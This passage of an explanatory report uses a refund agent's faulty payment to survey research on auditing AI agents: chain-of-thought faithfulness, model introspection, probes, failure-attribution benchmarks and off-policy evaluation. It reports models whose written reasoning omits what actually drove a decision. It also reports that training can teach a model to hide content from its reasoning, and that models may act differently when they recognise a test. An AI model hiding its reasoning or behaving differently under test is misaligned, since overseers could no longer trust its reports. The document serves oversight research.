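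The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason. In a similar log for order 5127, the system might mention that the customer is annoyed but justify the refund entirely by date. The choice of grader also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under the single judge. Faithfulness rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under Young's single judge, almost double Chen's figure, but Young's hints were also more explicit.

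A rougher count, based on keywords, found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A log that keeps only the reply to the customer would therefore lose most of them.

The refund agent received the customer's complaint in a message and the dates from a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information affects what a model writes down. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with identically worded evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When a model's answer followed those views, they checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

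All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a message. They also did so less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when they received a summary. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models, but in four of them mostly because they disclosed less about evidence in messages. The test concerned users' opinions, not dates, but it suggests that written reasons may be least complete when evidence comes from tools, which supply much of agents' information.

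Evidence on the newest commercial models comes mainly from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less of it in its more powerful models. They also report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less faithful than an earlier model in some situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors of such models need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Training a model to avoid certain content in its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to omit the content without changing what it does.

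### Testing whether the reasoning mattered

A hint experiment can show that the reasoning left something out. It doesn't show whether the reasoning that the model did write helped to produce the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which written reasoning can be misleading, each with its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Hint experiments can detect this.
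- The model may need to write something in order to reach its answer, although the words don't describe the computation that takes place. Researchers can test this by changing or removing part of the reasoning.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls.

The shop could apply the second test by changing "five days ago" to "20 days ago" in the agent's stated reason and letting the agent continue. If the agent still paid the refund, the date calculation probably didn't cause the decision.

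Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without editing the text. They stopped a model after every step of its reasoning and let it finish 50 times from that point. The importance of a step is the change it makes to the probability of the original answer:

importance = P(original answer, after the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

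Suppose an agent's log gives a reason for paying a refund, and we rerun the agent 50 times from just before that reason and 50 times from just after it. If the agent pays in 49 of the runs that start before the reason, the reason can't have contributed much. If it pays in only 20 of those runs, but in 49 of the runs that start after the reason, the reason made a large difference.

In one of Du's examples, a model working on a geometry problem wrote two sentences questioning whether it had made an error. The first had no effect. The second led the model to a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, although the two sentences look equally important. Few steps had a clear effect. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, about 2% did.

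Language models had trouble finding these steps from the text alone. Even the best untrained judge scored only about one-ninth of the highest score that random variation in the measurements allowed. After training, the judges reached about half that limit for responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% for responses that ended in a correct one. Obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to success, so an analyst may learn more from logs of failures.

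Du and colleagues also used their method on 100 moral questions, which they gave the small model with and without a hint. Without the hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly mattered to the answer. With the hint, this fell to 15%, because the answer was usually fixed before the model began to reason. In such cases, even reasoning that mentions the hint may have no effect on the answer.

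A score of zero doesn't mean a step was unnecessary, since the model may have been certain to take it. The measurements also come from small models working mostly on mathematics. Still, they show that a step can be easy to read yet have no effect on the outcome.

### Whether a model understands itself better than an outsider

The shop might expect the agent's own model to analyse the log best, because that model made the decisions. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for knowledge of one's own mind that other people can't get by observation. For example, a person can know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. A language model would have privileged access if it had information about itself that an outsider with the same records could not get.

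*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of models to test whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In one pair, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on many questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its response would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If Llama would have answered "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". They then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of records of Llama's behaviour. Both models had to predict what Llama would do on new kinds of task, without writing out any reasoning first.

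Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so greater ability can't explain Llama's advantage. When the roles were switched, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Extra records didn't close the gap, because the accuracy of the model predicting the other's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

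In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a different model, without training it to predict its new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating stored facts about itself. Binder and colleagues propose that the model simulates its own response and then reports a property of it.

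This ability has clear limits. The models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, or the length of a response, any better than always guessing the most common result would. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues accept that anyone who wants to know how a model would behave can simply run it.

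Later researchers disagree about how to explain the advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. According to the paper, a model does benefit from access to its own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that it is aware of its own processing. If the objection is right, the shop could get much of the same benefit from a closely related model.

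Some apparent self-knowledge comes from clues that anybody can read. A language model has a setting called temperature, which controls how random its output is, and one study found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed a stricter test, in which other models see the same prompt and sentence and also estimate the temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), this line of work found that the model generally reported a high temperature if the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, regardless of the real setting.

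*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it examined, a simple statistical classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model's reports about itself. It also describes a more promising experiment, in which researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for their features. The models could later report these weights in a new session, without seeing their earlier choices. A model without this training could not guess them. But the training may have taught the models a fact about themselves that they could recall without observing how they made each decision. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results on privileged access mixed.

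*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's explanations of its own decisions contain information that another model's explanations lack. In the study, 18 models made decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case. Their predictions were more accurate when they were given the model's own explanation than when they were given one from an unrelated model that had reached the same answer. The model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on a measure of how much an explanation improved the predictions, so an unrelated model's explanation could provide most of the benefit.

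If the shop presents order 5127 as the work of an unnamed agent so that the model judges it less leniently, the new context will give the model different internal states from those that led to the payment. To recreate the original states, the shop has to give the same model exactly the same text from the beginning. Removing the bias may therefore also remove some of the model's advantage as an insider.

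### Reading recorded internal states

Researchers can also examine the model's activations instead of its written account. They often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. The shop could collect activations from conversations with calm and annoyed customers, train a probe to tell the two sets apart, and apply it to order 5127.

A positive result would show that the model's internal state encoded the customer's annoyance, but not that the annoyance led to the refund. To test whether it did, researchers use *activation patching*, which replaces part of the internal state from one run with the corresponding part from another. They could run order 5127 again and insert activations from an otherwise identical conversation with a calm customer. If the agent then refused the refund, the replaced activations must have contributed to the original decision.

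This work is slow and requires specialists, so some researchers now train models to describe their own internal states. Belinda Li discusses this approach in *Introspective Interpretability*. Researchers first run experiments on the model to find out, for example, what an internal pattern represents, what happens when they patch it, or which words in the input affected the answer. They then train the model to predict these results in ordinary language. If trained this way, the refund agent might report that removing the customer's complaint would have changed its decision.

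Researchers can check such an explanation by running the experiment whose result it predicts. Li sets two further tests. Explanations should change when training changes the model's behaviour, and the model should explain itself more accurately than a second model with the same training, computing power and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Li reports that models passed the second test for three types of explanation, and that their advantage was greatest when training data was scarce.

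Several problems remain with training models to explain themselves. The training can change a model's behaviour so that the explanations it learned from no longer apply. Some test questions are too easy, because anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". The same part of a network can also represent different things in different contexts. It isn't yet clear whether a model trained to give one type of explanation can give other types without being trained on them.

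A model might also notice changes in its activations without special training. Researchers can test this by adding a known pattern to the activations, such as one associated with writing in capital letters, and asking the model whether it detects anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that this ability doesn't depend on what the pattern represents. If a model can tell that something is wrong but not what, it could flag a decision for review but not diagnose it.

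### When a repair doesn't need the inner cause

The shop may be able to fix the agent without knowing what happened inside the model. A few lines of code that block refunds after 14 days will work whether the agent misread the date or gave in to the customer. This fix is enough if the shop can state the correct result in advance and check for it every time. But if customer pressure was the real cause, the agent may still give in on matters the code doesn't cover, such as vouchers.

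Other repairs depend on a reliable link between a situation and a failure. Suppose the log contains 200 late requests, and the shop notices that the agent wrongly paid 24% of those with two dates in the order record but only 6% of those with one. It could respond by removing the second date. The full figures might look like this:

| | Annoyed customer | Calm customer |
|---|---|---|
| Two dates in the record | 24 of 80 wrongly paid | 0 of 20 |
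| One date in the record | 6 of 20 wrongly paid | 0 of 80 |

The agent wrongly paid 30% of the annoyed customers, regardless of how many dates their records contained, and none of the calm ones. The second date appeared to matter only because annoyed customers were more likely to have two dates in their records. The correlation would be good enough to decide which refunds to review, but removing the second date would probably not prevent any errors.

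The shop can check this by rerunning the same requests with politer messages, and then with only one date. Hint experiments use the same method, which can identify which part of the input influenced the decision even if the agent's explanation is false and nobody understands its activations.

An imperfect explanation can still suggest what to test. Mayne and colleagues measure its value by how many of the possible improvements in prediction it achieves:

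gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. The average gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 36.5%. However, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men. Someone relying on a note of the stated principle would have predicted that it would not steer.

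A link between situation and failure is also less useful when failures are rare. If the agent has made the mistake only once, the log can't show which features of the situation usually go with it. The shop can create test cases by varying that one request, but it has to guess which features to vary. The link may also disappear when a developer updates the model. Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test, and Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of this in their models. A repair could then pass every test and still fail with real customers, and the shop would need to know more about the inner cause.

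## Whether the faulty decision can be found by reading the log

Before the shop can work out why its agent went wrong, it has to find the faulty step. This looks easy for order 5127, because the agent took only three steps and one contains a wrong number. Logs of longer tasks can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the faulty step. The models have improved since 2025, but they still usually name the wrong step on long logs.

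### What counts as the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the faulty step by what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sub>t</sub> be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is a *decisive error* if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sub>t</sub>) = 0

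If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the faulty step.

The first wrong step in the refund log is the reason stated at 14:00:09, that the order arrived five days ago. If the agent relied on this calculation, correcting it would have prevented the refund, so it is also the decisive error. But if the agent paid because the customer was annoyed, it might still have paid even if it had written "20 days". The decisive error would then be the refund call at 14:00:11.

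An agent may also repair its own mistake. Suppose it had first looked up order 5172, noticed the mix-up and then looked up 5127. The wrong lookup would be the first mistake in the log, but correcting it would not have changed the outcome. In other cases, two mistakes may each be enough to cause the failure. If the agent had also misread a note as approving an exception, correcting only the date or only the misreading would still have left it with a reason to pay, so neither mistake would be decisive by itself.

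Many mistakes become apparent long after the agent makes them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed runs and found that the median run continued for 48 steps after the faulty step. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated a room's nightly price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but left the lodging cost unchanged.

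The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that the later steps become correct too. Taken literally, this would make almost any early mistake decisive, even one the agent repaired, because a run with no later mistakes should succeed. LongRCA Bench instead uses the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure and that no agent repaired. If one agent gives a wrong instruction and another follows it, the instruction is at fault.

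### The benchmarks and their labels

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 logs of failed runs, in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that often required web research. For each log, a model has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the faulty step. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and have up to 130 steps.

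Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. They judged each case from the log instead of rerunning the task, so a label is an informed opinion about what a correction would have achieved.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, in which a model has to find every error in a trace and classify it, for example as an invented fact, a misread tool result or a formatting error. These categories serve much the same purpose as Meta-AQUA's library of reasoning failures, but they also cover faults outside the agent, such as a missing password or a service that is down. The benchmark has 148 traces of research and software repair, with 841 labelled errors.

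Four people with experience in software debugging labelled the traces, and machine-learning researchers checked their work. Labelling and checking took nearly two hours per trace. Reviewers changed the labels on just over 5% of the steps in 63 traces. Deshpande and colleagues regard this as high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than independent labels from two people would be. The reviewers started from existing labels, and about 70% of the steps contained no error.

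LongRCA Bench measured how often independent labellers agreed. Its 22 labellers were computer science students, and the runs averaged 156 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time. In 38% of cases, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of its 1,200 runs because the label was still unclear or poorly supported. Scores on this benchmark therefore look less poor against what one careful person could achieve than against 100%.

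### Three ways of reading a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three methods on Who&When:

1. **All at once.** The model receives the whole log and names the agent and the step.
2. **One step at a time.** The model receives the log in order and decides at each step whether the agent has made a mistake. It stops at the first mistake it finds.
3. **Repeated halving.** The model receives the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half, and continues until one step remains.

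The table shows results for GPT-4o on the 58 longer logs. Random guessing would pick the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4% of the time.

| Method | Tokens per log | Right agent | Right step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% | 43.1% |
| One step at a time | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% | 36.2% |

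A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents and often gets close to the faulty step, but it rarely finds the exact one. On the short logs, it found the right step about 13% of the time, worse than random guessing (19%).

Reading the log one step at a time keeps the model's attention on details, but the model can't see whether the agent later repaired a mistake. The risk of a false alarm also grows with each step. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps and the real mistake is at step 50, the chance that it reaches step 50 without a false alarm is 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%.

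If a model searches a log by repeatedly halving it, one wrong choice of half is enough to lose the faulty step. A log of 64 steps requires six choices, and if the model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it will find the right step in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of cases. The model also discards half of the remaining log with each choice, and that half may contain evidence it needs, such as an order lookup that would have shown that a later date was wrong.

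Each method's token use depends on how much of the log it rereads. For a log of n steps, halving reads n + n/2 + n/4 + … steps, or roughly 2n, and it used about twice as many tokens as a single reading. If the model receives all the earlier steps again at each new step, it could read 1,275 steps in total for a 50-step log, although it often stops sooner.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined two methods, using the whole log to judge which agent was at fault and then checking only that agent's steps one at a time. The combined method found the faulty step in 12.3% of the longer logs but used 149,177 tokens per log.

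Outside feedback, in the form of the correct answer to the original question, helped on the short logs. When GPT-4o read one step at a time, it found the faulty step 25.5% of the time with the answer and 15.3% without it. On the longer logs, knowing the answer did not consistently help. Accuracy for all three methods fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

Wrong guesses can also be far from the faulty step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen-7B, missed by more than 30 steps in many of the longer logs.

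TRAIL was similarly difficult. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found both the location and the type of 18% of the errors in research traces and 5% of those in software traces. The software traces were too long for some models to process.

### What raised the scores in 2026

Stronger models have improved the results. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent commercial models on Who&When with simple prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short logs, identifying the exact step in 52% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on longer logs, with 39%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 longer logs, so a single log would change the second figure by almost 4 percentage points.

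The method used to read a log can matter more than the choice of model. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compares several methods on all 184 logs. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact faulty step with each method when given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Short logs | Longer logs | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, simple request | 39.7% | 3.4% | 12,400 |
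| Whole log, guided reasoning about causes | 50.0% | 29.3% | 13,300 |
| Several rounds of proposing and checking suspects | 47.6% | 36.2% | 53,500 |
| Reorganised log (CoLFA) | 52.4% | 32.8% | 10,700 |

Given a simple request, Sonnet 5.5 did no better on the longer logs than GPT-4o had in 2025. Guiding it through the possible causes raised its accuracy from 3% to 29% and used only 7% more tokens. The instructions therefore probably caused much of the earlier failure.

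CoLFA reorganises the log before the model reads it. It works backwards from the final result, following instructions that one agent gave another and distinctive numbers or phrases that appear in more than one step. In a longer version of the refund log, for example, the 60 euros in the payment call could lead back to the order lookup. The model receives the connected steps in detail, with references in place of repeated text, along with a brief overview of the whole run. With this method, GLM-5.3-Flash found the right step in 46.7% of all logs, compared with 46.2% for Sonnet 5.5.

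Leaving out detail is risky, because the model can choose only from the steps that CoLFA selected. Wang and colleagues warn that if a method discards the faulty step too early, later analysis can't recover it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that two methods that impose a structure on the log were less accurate at naming the responsible agent in some longer logs. This may be because they miss failures that don't fit the structure.

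Faulty steps are harder to find in the runs in LongRCA Bench. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17% of the time when it read the whole log. It reached 30% with a method that retrieves suspicious steps and checks whether each error was already present in the agent's instructions. That is closer to the 40% agreement between two student labellers, though the comparison is rough because experts settled the final labels.

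A model may stop reading a very long trace too soon. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that models tend to settle on the first plausible fault. They therefore told the model three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't examined. On TRAIL, this raised GPT-5.5's joint accuracy from 14.3% to 20.7% and Opus 4.8's from 13.3% to 15.2%. Just asking the models to reconsider raised their accuracy to only 17.0% and 13.5%.

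The extra searching raised the cost for Opus 4.8 from $1.59 to $3.43 per trace. Even then, the model read only about 24,000 tokens of new material per trace, while the median trace has 100,000. Progress on TRAIL has also been slower than it appears from the published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results from 2025, weighted by the number of traces, give a joint accuracy between 15% and 16%, and GPT-5.5 did no better than that until it received the extra instructions.

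On the short logs of Who&When, the same instructions lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%. The model had already read most of the evidence, so further prompting mainly led it to abandon correct answers, as in the self-correction experiments.

Another approach is to train a model specifically for attribution. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Wang and colleagues report that researchers also plant faults in working runs or replay failed ones with changes, because labelling by hand would be slow. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert the text of each step into numbers. A separate model then scores how unusual each step is in its sequence. StepFinder was more accurate on Who&When than methods that prompt a language model, and it used much less compute.

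Small models may detect more faults than they report. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of seven small models as the models processed the logs. When asked for the faulty step, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified it in at most 14% of short logs, but a probe identified it in 48%. The probe was trained on labelled logs, so part of its advantage may have come from information about where faults usually occur.

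### Why many logs can be clearer than one

A single log may contain several suspicious steps and no way to choose between them. If the same fault recurs, the shop can compare failed runs with successful ones. Suppose the agent handled 100 late refund requests and wrongly paid 20 of them:

| Feature of the log | Wrongly paid | Correctly refused | Share wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the order | 20 | 80 | 20% |
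| The agent apologised | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| The agent counted from the last update | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Looking up the order and apologising were no more common in failed runs than in successful ones. But the agent wrongly paid in 80% of the runs where it counted from the last update, and in only 5% (4 of 80) of the runs where it didn't. Wang and colleagues' FAMAS method scores agents and actions in a similar way across repeated runs of the same task.

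Unreliable verdicts on individual logs can also become useful when many are combined. Suppose 200 failures have the same cause, and a model picks the right step in only 30% of them. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten other steps, it picks the right step 60 times and each of the others 14 times. But if it picks the payment call in half of its wrong answers, because that is where the money left the account, the payment call is picked 70 times, more often than the right step.

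Zhang, Yin and colleagues found some evidence that totals across many logs are more reliable than results for single logs. In the 58 longer logs, all three reading methods most often attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent, as did the human labellers. There were only four agents to choose from, so this doesn't show that totals would also identify the faulty step.

Past diagnoses can also help with new logs. CORRECT, another method in Wang and colleagues' survey, condenses recurring failures into short patterns that a model can use when reading the next log. In Luo and colleagues' tests, CORRECT raised Sonnet 5.5's accuracy on Who&When from 28% to 43%. *TraceSIR* (2026) combines diagnoses from many traces into a single report for engineers, but its reports might be unclear for very large collections.

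Reading more logs is more useful than rereading the same one. When Raj and colleagues took a majority vote among four separate readings by Opus 4.8, its score for identifying types of error on TRAIL fell from 0.48 to 0.43 out of 1. A panel of four different models also scored 0.43. Rereading a log adds no new evidence, but the log of another failed run could.

### What a correct answer leaves open

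These scores measure agreement with human labels, not whether repairing the named step would make the next run succeed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this for CoLFA. According to Wang and colleagues, most attribution methods infer a plausible cause from patterns in logs without checking whether a change would alter the outcome. DoVer is an exception, since it edits the suspected message or plan and reruns the steps that follow.

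Sometimes no single step is at fault. Suppose one agent looks up the order and reports "18 March" without saying which date it means, and a second agent reasonably assumes it is the delivery date. The failure comes from the exchange between them, but a benchmark that attributes each failure to one agent and one step has no label for that. Wang and colleagues also find that current methods explain little about how an early error develops into the final failure. The shop would need to know this to decide where to put a check.

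The fault may also lie outside the agent, as in several of Meituan's categories. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out a faulty test or environment before blaming the agent. Reading the log once is a poor way to do this. Raj and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 the full records of 50 failed runs, some caused by a defect in the benchmark. The model identified 5% of these defects on its first reading and 50% after one more round of searching, with no false alarms.

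*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also argues that if the evidence fits several causes, an analyst should record the case as unresolved. Benchmarks that require one answer per log give models no credit for doing so. For order 5127, an analyst can say that the wrong number first appears at 14:00:09, but whether that number caused the refund is unresolved.

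## Whether a log can show what another choice would have led to

The log can't show whether the misread date caused the refund, because it records results only for the choices the agent made. Any diagnosis of a fault implies that a different choice, which the agent didn't make, would have turned out better.

A written rule can sometimes support that claim. The refund on order 5127 broke the 14-day limit, so a refusal would have been right. But no rule covers whether the shop's agent should refund a missing parcel at once or check with the courier first. Refunding at once may invite fraud and checking first may cause delays, and the shop can only compare the two by their results.

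### Estimating from other cases in the log

A large log may contain similar cases in which the agent chose differently. Off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how well a new way of deciding, or *policy*, would have done. The simplest method is *importance weighting*:

V = (1/n) Σ r<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>new</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) / p<sub>old</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

Here n is the number of logged decisions, r<sub>i</sub> the result of decision i, a<sub>i</sub> the choice, and x<sub>i</sub> what the agent knew at the time. The weight of each result is the new probability of that choice divided by the old one. Suppose the log covers 1,000 refund requests, and the shop is considering a policy that refunds at once half the time and checks first half the time:

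| Choice | Requests | Handled correctly | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 900 | 540 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 300 |
| Check first | 100 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 350 |

The agent handled 61% of the requests correctly, and the estimate for the new policy is (300 + 350) / 1,000, or 65%. More than half of the weighted total comes from 70 requests, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The shop could get the same precision by trying the new policy on about 150 requests.

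### Choices the agent rarely or never made

Importance weighting works only if the agent sometimes made each choice that the new policy would make. Suppose the agent had refunded at once in all 1,000 cases and handled 600 correctly. The log would contain no information about checking, so the true figure for the new policy could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. The formula would give 0.30, as though every check had failed.

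In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) developed a way to report this uncertainty for the advertising system of the search engine Bing. They discard cases with extreme weights and average the remaining weights to see how much of the new policy the log covers. The average would be 1 if the log covered all of the new policy's decisions. Here it is 0.5, so the log covers only half of them. They report this gap separately from the uncertainty due to a small sample, because collecting more data in the same way reduces only the small-sample uncertainty.

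The weights also multiply over a series of decisions. Suppose a task has 20 decisions, the old policy chose between two options at random each time, and the new one always takes the first option. Each matching decision has a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, so a run that matches on all 20 has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Every other run has a weight of zero. A log of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no match, which makes the estimate zero. About one such log in a thousand will contain a match, and if that run succeeded, the estimated success rate will be over 1,000, although a success rate can't exceed 1.

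This problem is worse for language models, because every token is a choice. If a new model is 5% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 200-token reply, the weight of that reply is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Two methods replace this unstable calculation with an assumption. *OTROPE* (2026) matches the new model's replies to similar replies in the log, and assumes that similar replies have similar results. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the log and runs the new agent in it. This assumes that the simulator behaves like the real environment.

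Bottou and colleagues found another way to keep the weights small. Bing's scores for ads determined the layout of the page, but users saw only the layout. The researchers compared the probabilities of layouts instead of scores, which let them estimate the effects of a much wider range of changes from the same data. Similarly, the shop could compare the probabilities of refunding and checking instead of the probabilities of exact replies, as long as the wording doesn't affect the result.

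### Causes that the log leaves out

The estimate of 0.65 also assumes that chance determined which 100 requests the agent checked. If the agent checked only suspicious requests, its 70% success rate comes from difficult cases, and checking might work better on ordinary ones. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones:

| Treatment | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
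|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
| Less invasive procedure | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

The less invasive procedure had the better overall success rate, but surgery did better for both sizes of stone. Doctors had mostly used the less invasive procedure on small stones, which are easier to treat. If the records had left out stone size, nobody could have discovered this from the data.

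According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), such hidden causes can arise when whoever made the decision knew more than the data records. The shop has an advantage over a hospital because it can store everything that its agent's model received. If the log contains the model's complete input, and the only other influence on the choice was random sampling, there is no hidden cause. Even with complete records, however, an agent that consistently checks suspicious requests will almost never check an ordinary one, so the log will again lack examples of the alternative.

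If analysts can't rule out a hidden cause, they can calculate how much it might matter. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods in which the analyst sets a limit on the hidden cause's influence and gets a range instead of a single estimate. For example, suppose the agent was between half and twice as likely to check a request if checking would settle it correctly as it was to check any other request. Checking would then succeed on between 54% and 82% of all requests. Immediate refunds succeeded 60% of the time, which is within that range, so the log would not establish which choice is better. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) warns that standard methods are biased when there is a hidden cause and can lead to harmful decisions.

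### Correcting predictions with logged results

An analyst could also train a model to predict the result of each choice, but the predictions may be wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine predictions with importance weighting:

V = (1/n) Σ [ q(x<sub>i</sub>, new) + w<sub>i</sub> × (r<sub>i</sub> − q(x<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>)) ]

Here q(x<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) is the predicted result of the logged choice, q(x<sub>i</sub>, new) is the average prediction for the choices the new policy would make, and w<sub>i</sub> is the same weight as before. The second part corrects the predictions using their errors on the logged cases.

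Suppose the model correctly predicts that 60% of immediate refunds will go well, but overestimates the success rate of checking at 80%. It would predict 0.70 for the new policy. It predicted 80 successes for the 100 logged checks, but there were 70, so its errors add up to −10. With a weight of 5, these errors lower the estimate by 50/1,000, to 0.65. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors cancel out and the weights have little effect on the estimate. The estimate is therefore accurate if either the predictions or the old policy's probabilities are good. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the estimate also varied less than those from earlier methods in extensive tests.

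The method can't supply results for choices the agent never made, because the log contains no outcomes for correcting those predictions. An unrecorded factor that affected both the agent's choices and their results can also bias both the predictions and the weights.

### Rerunning a task with one step changed

The shop can restore the agent and its tools to an earlier state, change one step and let the agent continue, instead of estimating what would have happened. A language model may act differently each time, so the shop needs several reruns.

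In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns the agent from each step in turn to find the point at which a failure became unavoidable, much as Du and colleagues did with steps of reasoning. Early steps nearly always appear to matter, because rerunning them also reruns everything that follows. Shah therefore selects the last step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. Suppose the agent refuses to refund order 5127 in 60% of the reruns that start by rewriting the reason given at 14:00:09, but in none of those that start at the payment call. In that case, the agent became committed to paying when it wrote the reason. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

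Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, compared changing one step with restarting the whole task. They used 536 failed runs on web tasks by three systems of cooperating agents:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the task | 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart after the system criticises its answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Replay and change the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
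| Replay and change a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay and change a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |

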